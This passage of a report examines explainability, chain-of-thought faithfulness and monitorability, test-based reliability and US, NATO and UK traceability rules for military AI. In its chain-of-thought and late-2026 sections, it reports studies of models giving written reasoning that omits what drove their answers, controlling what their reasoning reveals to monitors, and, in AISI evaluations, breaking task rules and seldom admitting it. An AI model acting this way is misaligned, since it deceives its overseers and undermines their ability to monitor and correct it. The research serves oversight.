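*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that some methods may fail these checks because of the tasks used in the tests rather than the methods themselves. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, any map has little to highlight besides the digit. The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that, for some methods, the maps looked much the same before and after randomisation but differed on a numerical measure.

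Passing the weight-scrambling check is weak evidence that a heat map is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A map that changes when someone scrambles the weights must depend on them, but it could still highlight the barrel when the network used the earth. An army that buys a heat-map tool should therefore ask for these checks, and then for tests with edited pictures of its own vehicles and terrain.

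### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of relying on better tools to explain black boxes. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.

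Suppose a simple explanatory model gives the same answer as a network in 90 cases out of 100. In the other ten, it explains an answer that the network didn't give. Even in the 90, it may rely on different features, such as the barrel when the network used the earth. The user can't tell which explanations are wrong. Rudin adds that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. An official who has a plausible explanation has less reason to replace the model.

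Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, although the trade-off that DARPA assumed suggests that they can't do some of the work. Researchers have since built readable image classifiers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one that separates the contributions of small patches of the picture. In the tank example, such a classifier ought to attribute most of the score to the patches showing earth, which would expose the problem, although it wouldn't explain why earth counts towards "hostile". Models designed to be interpretable still need testing, and the 2025 classifier's maps did change greatly when its developers ran the weight-randomisation check.

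Imperfect explanations can also be useful to testers. When Charles River Analytics tried and failed to explain its Amidar agent's moves, it discovered that the agent had memorised them. A tester can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check it with experiments. Rudin's objection is strongest when someone uses an explanation to justify a particular decision, such as an attack.

The advice to use readable models is hard to follow for tasks that call for a language model. No readable model can summarise a thousand intercepted messages nearly as well, so a force must either accept an opaque model or have people do the work.

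### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, each based on the text so far. Newer "reasoning models" write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are another output of the same opaque network, and the answer may depend on something they leave out. Readers may still take the steps as the reasons for the answer, because they often read like an analyst's notes.

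*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that the network had already fixed | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the steps helps the network compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and check whether performance falls as expected |
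| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the steps without changing their meaning, and check whether performance falls |

Most of the published figures come from tests that add a hint to a question. Suppose researchers ask a model which of four units sent a radio message, and it answers B. They ask again in a fresh session, adding the line: "An analyst on the last shift thought it was C." If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the chain of thought. If it discusses the call sign and the location but not the analyst's opinion, it has left out the likely reason for the change. The score is the share of these changed answers for which the model describes the hint's influence.

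According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models' reasoning could rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Reasoning models do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested three of them on multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the cue's influence in 59% of the answers the cue had changed, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 still didn't acknowledge the cue's influence in about two in five of those answers.

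The rate also depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Leaving out a helpful hint hides how much the model depended on help. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would credit the model with solving the puzzle and expect it to solve the next one unaided.

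Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether convoy A is larger than convoy B and when asked whether B is larger than A. Each argument might look sound on its own, so an analyst who asked only one question would see nothing wrong. Reasoning models were also generally more faithful in this study, but not entirely.

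In other experiments, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that models could still reach the right answer. If a model reaches the same answer without the steps that supposedly led to it, those steps did not produce the answer.

None of these scores measures what share of a model's reasoning is true. Chua and Evans acknowledge that they measured only whether models describe the influence of cues. Parcalabescu and Frank, whom *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites, say that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because it proves that some of the text is unfaithful, while a good score shows only that one kind of test found no unfaithfulness.

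### The position in late 2026

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, much recent research focuses on the more practical question of whether reading the chain of thought helps people catch bad behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One requirement is that the text is legible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds coverage, meaning that the text includes all the reasoning the model needed, and treats faithfulness separately. People can spot a dangerous plan from an incomplete account if it reveals enough, but they can also be misled by a false account that looks clear and thorough.

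In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that changes in how developers train models might make their chains of thought harder to monitor. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* still rated most leading reasoning models as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

The outlook was worse a year later. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

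One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. The institute had models answer mathematics problems without writing out steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier result was about six minutes. As this ability grows, models need a chain of thought less, and readers have less reason to assume that the answer came from it.

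In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text during their initial training, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can help a model control what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers can't easily give up better text prediction, because it is also a main source of better performance.

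These trends don't prove that written reasoning has become less faithful. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write down the steps it uses. The institute measured control over the text by instructing models to leave things out, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The results of the developers' own faithfulness tests differ. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an older model's in some scenarios, while Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful thinking have been improving in its more powerful models. The two companies measure faithfulness differently, so these results don't show which company's models are more faithful.

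Asking the model afterwards what it did is no more dependable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an experiment in which AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five sometimes broke the rules or went beyond what the task allowed. When AISI asked them about it, they identified the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't discussed it in their chains of thought. AISI treats its counts of rule-breaking as lower bounds because its detection method may have missed some cases. It doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but it names military decision-making as a field where such behaviour would be especially dangerous, because unintended actions can have such serious consequences.

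### Language models in targeting support

US forces have brought tools of this kind close to targeting decisions, but little public information is available. Much of it comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg News story, republished by NDTV, that was mainly about the revised US targeting doctrine.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon is building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster | Confirmed by Cameron Stanley, its Chief Digital and AI Officer |
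| It will field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting | Confirmed as a plan in the same announcement |
| Its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions | The Pentagon's own account of its practice |
| The US military used Anthropic's AI tools in its Iran operations | Reported by Bloomberg, without a named source |
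| A language model recommended particular targets in Iran | Not established by Bloomberg's report |

Anthropic makes the Claude language models and supplies tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. Bloomberg doesn't specify what the tools did in the Iran operations. They could have ranked targets, translated messages or drafted summaries. Bloomberg also mentions the Pentagon's investigation of a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but doesn't attribute the strike to AI.

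Stanley's statement doesn't name the models behind the new network, but in 2026 "AI agent" usually means a language model that can use other software to carry out a task. Stanley said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Anthropic and the Pentagon have fallen out over Anthropic's position that humans should make the final decision to use force and that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

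Human judgement is a weaker safeguard if the human relies on unfaithful reasons. Suppose an agent reads thousands of messages and drone reports and ranks a building third on a list of suspected command posts. In its written reasons, it cites the antennas on the roof and the cars that arrive at night. An analyst confirms both and approves the building. But the agent ranked it that high because of an old database entry describing it as military, which the written reasons don't mention. The entry is like the planted hint in the experiments. If the army left the building years ago, the analyst has approved it without checking the outdated entry, based on two facts that could also be true of a hotel.

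A network of agents could make the omission harder to find. If one agent passes its summary to a second agent that compares targets, the old entry is missing from everything the second agent and the commander receive.

The analyst can check for such influences without relying on the written reasons by deleting the database entry and running the agent again. If the building falls from third place to eightieth, the ranking depended on the entry. But the analyst has to guess what to delete, and deleting one document won't reveal the influence if another contains the same mistake. Repeating the run also takes time. Planners preparing a strike for the next day may have enough time, but a crew deciding whether to fire at an approaching aircraft does not.

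A force could also run hint tests before it adopts a model. It would plant outdated entries and colleagues' opinions in realistic intelligence files and count how often the model's written reasons mention them. DeepSeek-R1's results on helpful and harmful hints suggest testing each kind of hint separately and repeating the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

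## Predictability and reliability as an alternative to explanation

An army can measure how often a model's answers are right even if it can't find out why the model gave them. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that soldiers who deploy an autonomous system mainly need to predict what it will do. He considers explanations of its behavior useful chiefly to the engineers who build and repair it.

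### The case for tested performance

Wood's argument, which two later papers extend, runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers can use a weapon responsibly if they know when it will work and when it won't, and act on that knowledge.
2. They can know this without knowing what goes on inside it. Commanders already rely on people, dogs and munitions whose inner workings they can't inspect.
3. For an opaque machine, the knowledge comes from testing it in many conditions, using it only within limits that the tests support, and pairing it with someone who knows it well.
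4. Explanations during a mission add little to this knowledge and sometimes damage it.
5. An armed force may therefore use an opaque machine even if nobody can explain its decisions.

Militaries already use many weapons on the basis of predictability and reliability rather than explanation. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals typical of radar stations and jammers, and a ship's close-in defences react mainly to the speed and heading of an approaching object. Most such weapons contain no AI. Wood says that training teaches soldiers when a weapon is likely to cause an accident, without their having to learn how to design or repair it.

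These munitions provide weaker support for trusting neural networks than they seem to. The soldier can't read the missile's code, but an engineer can, and the rules in that code also apply on terrain where nobody has tested the missile. No engineer can read a large neural network in this way.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) points out that commanders trust soldiers without seeing into their minds. He draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people judge trustworthiness by whether someone is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. Wood thinks an opaque machine could earn trust on every count except sincerity by performing well in tests. Those tests have to measure restraint as well as accuracy. A system that hits every enemy vehicle may do so without taking account of civilians nearby. One that holds fire in doubtful cases will hit fewer vehicles but may deserve more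 trust.

Wood's doubts about explanations in battle vary with the human's role. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Beforehand, the system could only list the factors that might affect its decisions in situations it might meet, and that list would be either too long to use or too short to be representative.

A supervisor might have only seconds to read an explanation, and it could be misleading. Wood repeats an example from Rudin in which two heat maps of the same photograph look almost identical, though one supposedly shows why the animal is a Siberian husky and the other why it is a flute. A fuller explanation would take longer to read and might require training in computer science. Wood also worries that commanders given explanations will believe that anyone can operate the system, or that experience with one system is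 enough to operate another. Explainability could then become a "check box" that replaces proper training.

The argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith, set their machines to hold fire in doubtful cases, and don't let those machines keep learning after deployment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds a presumption against opaque systems. It treats a commander's judgement as a resource that runs down with use. Wood and Rebera argue that a commander should consider an opaque system only if the decisions ahead would otherwise exhaust that resource, and simpler software and other people can't take over enough of the work.

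In their example, an enemy is massing drones and troops but has not yet attacked. The commander can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens another front. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and make the other targeting decisions herself. She could also limit where and how long the system operates.

Wood and Rebera write that setting such limits requires a minimal understanding of how the system functions and what mistakes it might make. A commander who lacks this understanding shouldn't deploy the system. This is a partial concession to the case for explanation, because someone has to understand the system a little before its test record is useful.

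### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an army will accept a target-recognition system only if it marks a civilian vehicle as hostile in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. Testers run *n* independent trials, chosen at random from the conditions in which the army will use the system, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The testers want a system that fails once in 1,000 uses to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

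0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate they want to rule out.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Good systems can also fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses has half the failure rate the army allows, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. They would also have to set that rule in advance, because testers who keep extending a test until the system passes will approve some bad systems.

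A system that passes can still cause harm. If its true failure rate is just under the limit, an army that uses it 10,000 times should expect it to mark nearly ten civilian vehicles as hostile.

The trials also have to be independent. If the software always gives the same output for the same scene, running that scene 3,000 times reveals no more than running it once. Armies can't stage thousands of varied battles, so they rely partly on simulation. US policy requires testing, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive modelling and simulation alongside live tests. But 3,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. Testers still have to show that real dust, smoke and camouflage affect the software as the simulated versions do.

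Test records also depend on honest reporting. An article in War on the Rocks argues that tests exist to find problems, and that developers will be less open about problems if every setback leads to calls to abandon the weapon. A force that relies on test records instead of explanations has a particular interest in knowing about failures.

### New surroundings, enemies and updates

Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 2,700 in desert and 300 in towns. Its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for that mixture of terrain. But the 300 town trials show only that its failure rate in towns is probably below about 1 in 100, so an army that then fights only in towns could see ten times as many failures as it agreed to accept.

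Testing each set of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Ten kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 120 combinations. At 2,995 trials each, that comes to 359,400 trials, and testing different vehicles would require even more.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) expects war to produce many such scenarios. Autonomous systems need data that match what their developers used, which are hard to collect in combat. He concludes that failures are inevitable, but that nobody can anticipate what they will be.

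An enemy can also make rare failures common. Suppose a certain pattern of tape makes the network classify any tank as a lorry, and a similar pattern appears by chance in one scene in a million. Testers running 3,000 random trials would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every tank, and the network will miss nearly all of them.

People may not be able to see such patterns. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, by Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), takes its title from an experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a school bus caused a network to label it an ostrich. Testers can look for these weaknesses by attacking the system, as the guidebook recommends, but if their attacks fail, they learn only that the system withstands attackers as skilled as they are.

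After a software update, the old trials may not fully apply. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the map display can't affect targeting. Retraining a neural network can change weights throughout it, so a clean record for the old version is only suggestive evidence about the new one. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks, leaving no time for a full review.

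At 100 trials a day, 2,995 trials would take 30 days. A force that retrained its system every month would finish testing each version just as the next one replaced it. The University of York's *Pyramid of predictability* describes an ideal in which engineers verify every change to a system's operation under all conditions. An army whose enemy changes its camouflage every week can't wait 30 days to test an update, but if it skips the update, it will be using a system tested against old camouflage.

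### What understanding adds to a test record

In his 2020 study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel distinguished predictability from understandability. A good test record is evidence only of predictability, and even a reliable system may not be fully predictable. Wood quotes the study's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but its operators can't know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do.

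Wood replies that the same is true of a human scout, or of a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle. This is a fair answer to the tunnel example, but it doesn't explain where those predictions come from.

A system's test record can support predictions about how it will handle obstacles like those in the tests. For a new kind of obstacle, someone has to judge whether the record still applies, and that depends on what the system responds to. If two networks have each recognised tanks in 3,000 desert trials without a mistake, but one relies on gun barrels and the other on the banks of earth behind the tanks, only the first is likely to work on a paved street. Their test records are identical, so an army needs some knowledge of how the networks work to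 choose between them.

Engineers can obtain this knowledge with fairly little work. If every tank on the test range sits behind a bank of earth, a dozen edited pictures will probably expose the mistake, while thousands more trials there won't. Engineers can get ideas for which edits to try from an explanation, or from failing to find one, as happened with the Amidar agent. Wood would accept this use of explanations, since he thinks they help designers and troubleshooters.

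The harder question is whether explanations help an operator recognise a situation that the tests didn't cover. If they did, the benefit could be large. Suppose one mission in ten is unfamiliar, and a system fails once in 1,000 familiar missions and once in 20 unfamiliar ones. It will fail about once in 170 missions overall, and about 85% of the failures will occur in unfamiliar missions. An operator who could identify those missions and keep the system out of them would reduce the failure rate to one in 1,000.

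Operators can sometimes catch a system's mistakes without an explanation. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that flags a person as a threat. A security officer catches the mistake by checking the video and seeing that the person is unarmed. A warning from software that monitors its own competence, as in DARPA's CAML program, could also help. In two experiments with RoboLeader, giving reasons helped people reject bad advice in one but not the other, which suggests that explanations do not reliably help operators catch mistakes.

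In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the campaign organisation Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue for a more modest requirement. They say that users who don't understand a weapon well enough can't predict its effects. Users need to know the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack, but they don't need programming skills.

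An anti-radiation missile's profile is a type of radar signal, which a soldier can learn in training. The profile used by a neural network trained on photographs is whatever combination of features the network has learned to associate with a target. Its developers may be unable to describe that combination, so even this modest requirement would rule out some opaque weapons.

Testers can't certify a single level of predictability for all users and settings. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, say that predictability and understandability aren't fixed or universally measurable, partly because they depend on who is using the system and where. This is one reason states at the Geneva talks have trouble agreeing on what "predictable" should mean.

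According to Spazian and colleagues, it may also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically foresee, even though everyone knows that autonomous systems sometimes fail. A commander who relies on a test record is in this position, because the record may show that up to ten uses in 10,000 will go wrong but not which ones.

### Dogs and their handlers

Wood proposes that armed forces treat the people who work with opaque systems as handlers, like the soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler would take part in the system's training and try to trick it into making mistakes. On operations, the handler would decide when it was safe and lawful to use the system, and would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians investigate any failures. Wood thinks a force can't buy a finished AI system and expect to use it well,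 just as a stranger can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

Wood's main example is his own dog, Buddy. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including how Buddy sniffs when looking for a place to relieve himself and when looking for food he knows is nearby. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs "faster and more frantic" when he smells food wouldn't know how fast Buddy usually sniffs. Wood argues that familiarity gives a handler knowledge that a written explanation can't convey.

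The example also supports the case for understanding. Wood distinguishes the sniffs because they have different causes, and the cause determines what he should do. If Buddy has smelled food, which might poison him, Wood has to put him on the leash immediately. Wood can't inspect Buddy's brain, but he has a fairly good idea of what Buddy wants and uses it to predict what Buddy will do.

Dog handlers have clues to a dog's behaviour that they lack with software. People know hunger and fear from their own lives, and a frightened dog usually shows its fear in its posture before it misbehaves. A neural network that mistakes a farm lorry for a tank may give the lorry the same confidence score as a real tank. A handler can usually see what has distracted a dog, but may be unable to see the pattern that has fooled a network. A dog also stays much the same from day to day, while an update can replace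 software overnight.

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and AI systems. Dogs make mistakes because of fear or excitement, often in particular circumstances, whereas an AI system's mistake may come from bad training data and indicate a wider fault. Many machines can share that fault, so while restraining one badly behaved dog deals with the danger, grounding one drone leaves the same software running in all the others.

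Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software and loading it into replaceable vehicles, so that the partnership survives the loss of a vehicle.

Familiarity may not even make people good at prediction. In 2024 Wood wrote that a dog's handler would probably predict its actions far better than an animal psychologist could. But in a footnote to his 2026 paper, he cautioned that familiarity may not translate directly into predictability and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Owners aren't always good at predicting their pets' behaviour, though they can sense when something is wrong.

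Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers learn to anticipate a neural network's errors. In Oregon State's study for DARPA, participants did not get better at predicting the tank agent over 14 decisions. A handler would have months to practise, so this is only weak evidence against the proposal. An army could test the proposal by asking soldiers who had helped train a system, and similar soldiers who hadn't, to predict its answers to new pictures. Giving half of each group explanations would also help settle whether they improve a handler's intuition or dull it, which Wood leaves open.

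### Which systems suit which approach

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to discussing very different systems under one label. The objection applies here because the choice between testing and explanation depends heavily on the system.

Testing works best for a machine with a narrow task, fixed software and a limited range of surroundings, such as a warship's missile defence system on the open sea. Engineers can test it repeatedly against target drones, few civilians are nearby, and the crew has no time to read an explanation. Wood makes a similar case for the AI pilots that DARPA developed for dogfights between fighter jets. They are almost certainly opaque, but he thinks they are unlikely to attack the wrong target in that setting. Both cases depend on keeping the machines within those limits. A missile defence system that is safe on the open sea needs different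 tests before a ship uses it beneath an airline route, where the crew of the Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner.

The case for understanding how a system works is much stronger when a learned system selects ground targets in areas where civilians are present. The surroundings vary too much for testers to cover them all, the enemy is trying to deceive the system, and a rare failure can kill civilians. Engineers need to know which features the system relies on before a commander can set sensible limits on its use. The operator doesn't necessarily need a heat map of those features during the attack.

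Another reason decision-support software is difficult to justify by test results is that testers may never learn which outputs were wrong, and they can't calculate a failure rate without knowing that. If software ranks a building as a probable command post and the army destroys it, nobody may ever find out whether the ranking was right. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also excludes decision aids that don't act physically. Explanations are more useful in decision support than in missile defence, because an analyst often has time to check them against other evidence.

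For the most destructive weapons, neither reliability nor explanation is enough. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, points out that risk rises with the power of the munition, and calls for a ban on autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. Nearly 30,000 trials without a failure would show only that such a submarine's software fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a limit far too high for a nuclear launch. An explanation would be of little use after the launch.

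Wallach also considers it foolhardy to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, its test record and any explanation engineers have given of how it works apply to an earlier version of the software.

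## Traceability and transparency in the rules of armed forces

A commander may know from test records to expect up to ten failures in 10,000 uses of a weapon. When one of those failures kills someone, investigators need traceability, the ability to reconstruct that use from records. American rules on military AI require traceability by name, but they mostly concern how developers build a system and contain little about what the system must record while it runs.

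### Replaying one engagement

If the drone operator accepted the network's "hostile" label for the farm lorry and a missile killed the driver, an investigator would need records like these to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | Hypothetical entry | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40,000 labelled pictures, with their sources | Whether the network had seen farm vehicles |
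| Model version | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of its weights | Whether the drone carried the version that passed the tests |
| Settings | Alert the operator at a score of 0.80 or more | Whether the unit had changed the approved limits |
| Sensor input | Raw image, time, position, camera mode | What the network received |
| Output and confidence | "Hostile", 0.91 | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
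| Display | Cropped picture, heat map, caption | What the operator saw |
| Operator action | Opened no other view, approved after six seconds | How the operator used the available time |

The investigator first puts the log entries on one timeline, because the drone and the control station have separate clocks. If the clocks differ by five seconds, the log may show the operator approving a picture before it arrived.

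The next check is whether the drone was running the approved software. The software file's fingerprint, which engineers call a hash, is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single weight in the network changes the code. If the drone's code doesn't match the approved version's, somebody installed the wrong version, and the force was relying on tests of a different network.

The investigator then feeds the saved image into the saved version. The two scores should match, apart from small rounding differences between processors. If the rerun gives 0.74 instead of 0.91, the log is incomplete. Perhaps the drone analysed the raw image but stored a compressed copy.

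Suppose, finally, that the operator's unit had lowered the alert level from the approved 0.95 to 0.80 to catch more targets. The lorry scored 0.91, so it would not have reached the operator under the approved setting. The log would then be evidence of an officer's decision as well as a mistake by the network.

Such records have settled disputes. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, US Navy investigators examined data recorded by the ship's Aegis system and found that the airliner had been climbing, although members of the crew had reported that it was descending. The system had tracked the aircraft's altitude correctly, so investigators could trace the error to the crew's understanding.

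A weapon that destroys itself is harder to investigate. If a one-way attack drone's camera produces 8 megabits of video a second and jamming reduces its link to 0.1 megabits a second, the drone can send back only one eightieth of the video before it explodes. Its designers might have it send only the pictures in which its target-detection network found a target. Investigators could then study an attack on a lorry, but they would have no pictures of tanks that the network overlooked.

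For a language model, the log has to include the instructions it received, every document it retrieved, the exact model version and any settings that control randomness. It also has to include the messages AI agents sent each other. Such a log could show that an agent read an outdated database entry before it ranked a building as a command post, but not that the entry determined the ranking.

### What a complete log leaves unexplained

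The same gap exists for the lorry, even if every record in the table survives. In a simple network, each layer calculates its numbers from those of the layer before:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*ₖ)

Here *h*₀ is the image, *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the saved weights of layer *k*, and *f* is a fixed function. The investigator can therefore recompute every number inside the network, including the final 0.91, and still not know what in the picture produced that value.

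A rule-based air defence system is easier to investigate because its log can record which firing rule an object's speed and path satisfied. With the network, investigators can only use the log to run experiments. They first have to suspect that the irrigation bank affected the score. They can then replace it with road in the saved image and see whether the score falls. If it does, the training records may help to explain why, for example if 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures of enemy tanks also contained a bank. Investigators could not run these experiments if the force had kept only the label and the score.

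How much this matters depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An officer looking into the operator's conduct may learn enough from the six seconds and the unopened views. Engineers deciding whether to ground the other drones need to know what caused the mistake, because every drone with version 4.2 shares that cause.

### What US rules require

In February 2020, the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. The principle also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. It does not mention logging each use, so a force that fully documented its training data could argue that it had complied even if it kept no record of what a weapon's camera captured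 when the weapon fired.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, makes the five principles mandatory for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires designers to use, where appropriate, technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, the clause requires that people be able to explain the technology, but not that the weapon explain itself. An engineer who can describe how a network was trained might satisfy it without knowing why the network labelled a particular lorry as hostile. The directive neither defines "explainable" nor names the relevant personnel. How much explainability is appropriate depends partly on the harm an unintended attack could do.

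Its requirements for operators are more specific. An interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by indicating which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is mostly level 1 information in the SAT model. A display could comply without showing why the system selected a target or how uncertain the identification was.

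The first version of the directive (Department of Defense, 2012) called for "traceable" feedback, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent". Traceable feedback would let someone follow a warning back to the sensor that caused it, while transparent feedback need only be easy to understand. This may be only a change of wording. The clause on explainable technologies is a more substantial addition, since the corresponding list in 2012 ended with interfaces and controls.

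Large parts of military autonomy fall outside the directive. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so the Army's squad robot, which researchers used for much of their work on transparent displays, would not have to meet its interface rules. It covers weapon systems that point out or prioritise targets for an operator, but not systems that aren't weapons. Planning software that ranks buildings for a headquarters could therefore fall outside it, even if a commander later attacks the buildings at the top of the list.

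### How the Pentagon checks

Weapons covered by the directive must pass legal review and realistic testing, including further tests after software changes. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who chose the target. If an operator chooses a particular formation of tanks and a missile homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. If the operator sends the missile to look for any tank of a certain model, it counts as autonomous because nobody has chosen a specific group.

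Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the three officials must verify that its interface meets the rules on clarity, feedback and controls, and that operators and commanders have training that helps them understand the functions, capabilities and limits of its autonomy. Their checklist covers the requirement for explainable technologies only indirectly, through the check that the weapon's AI is consistent with the ethical principles, including "traceable".

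Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from the senior review. Aegis and Patriot, whose displays contributed to the accidents of 1988 and 2003, would probably qualify in their defensive role. Their interfaces would still have to meet the general rules, but three senior officials would not have to confirm that they do. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

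The directive binds the armed services, but everyone who checks compliance under it works for the US government. It does not list what a weapon must record during an attack. Programs must collect data after initial operational testing, but the contents of a log depend on instructions from the Pentagon's director of testing, which may differ between weapons.

### Allied principles and an engineering standard

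NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. Under the principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle does not specify who must understand the applications. NATO or its member countries can carry out checks, and in 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

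The UK's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is closer to a working rule, since its first part is a directive to the ministry's own organisations. It applies an earlier British principle that "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to achieve this. The British principle is broader than the American one, which covers the technology and the methods behind it, because it also mentions outputs. An officer could cite the British principle when asking why a program ranked a particular building third. JSP 936 also requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry, so the officer could complain to the one responsible.

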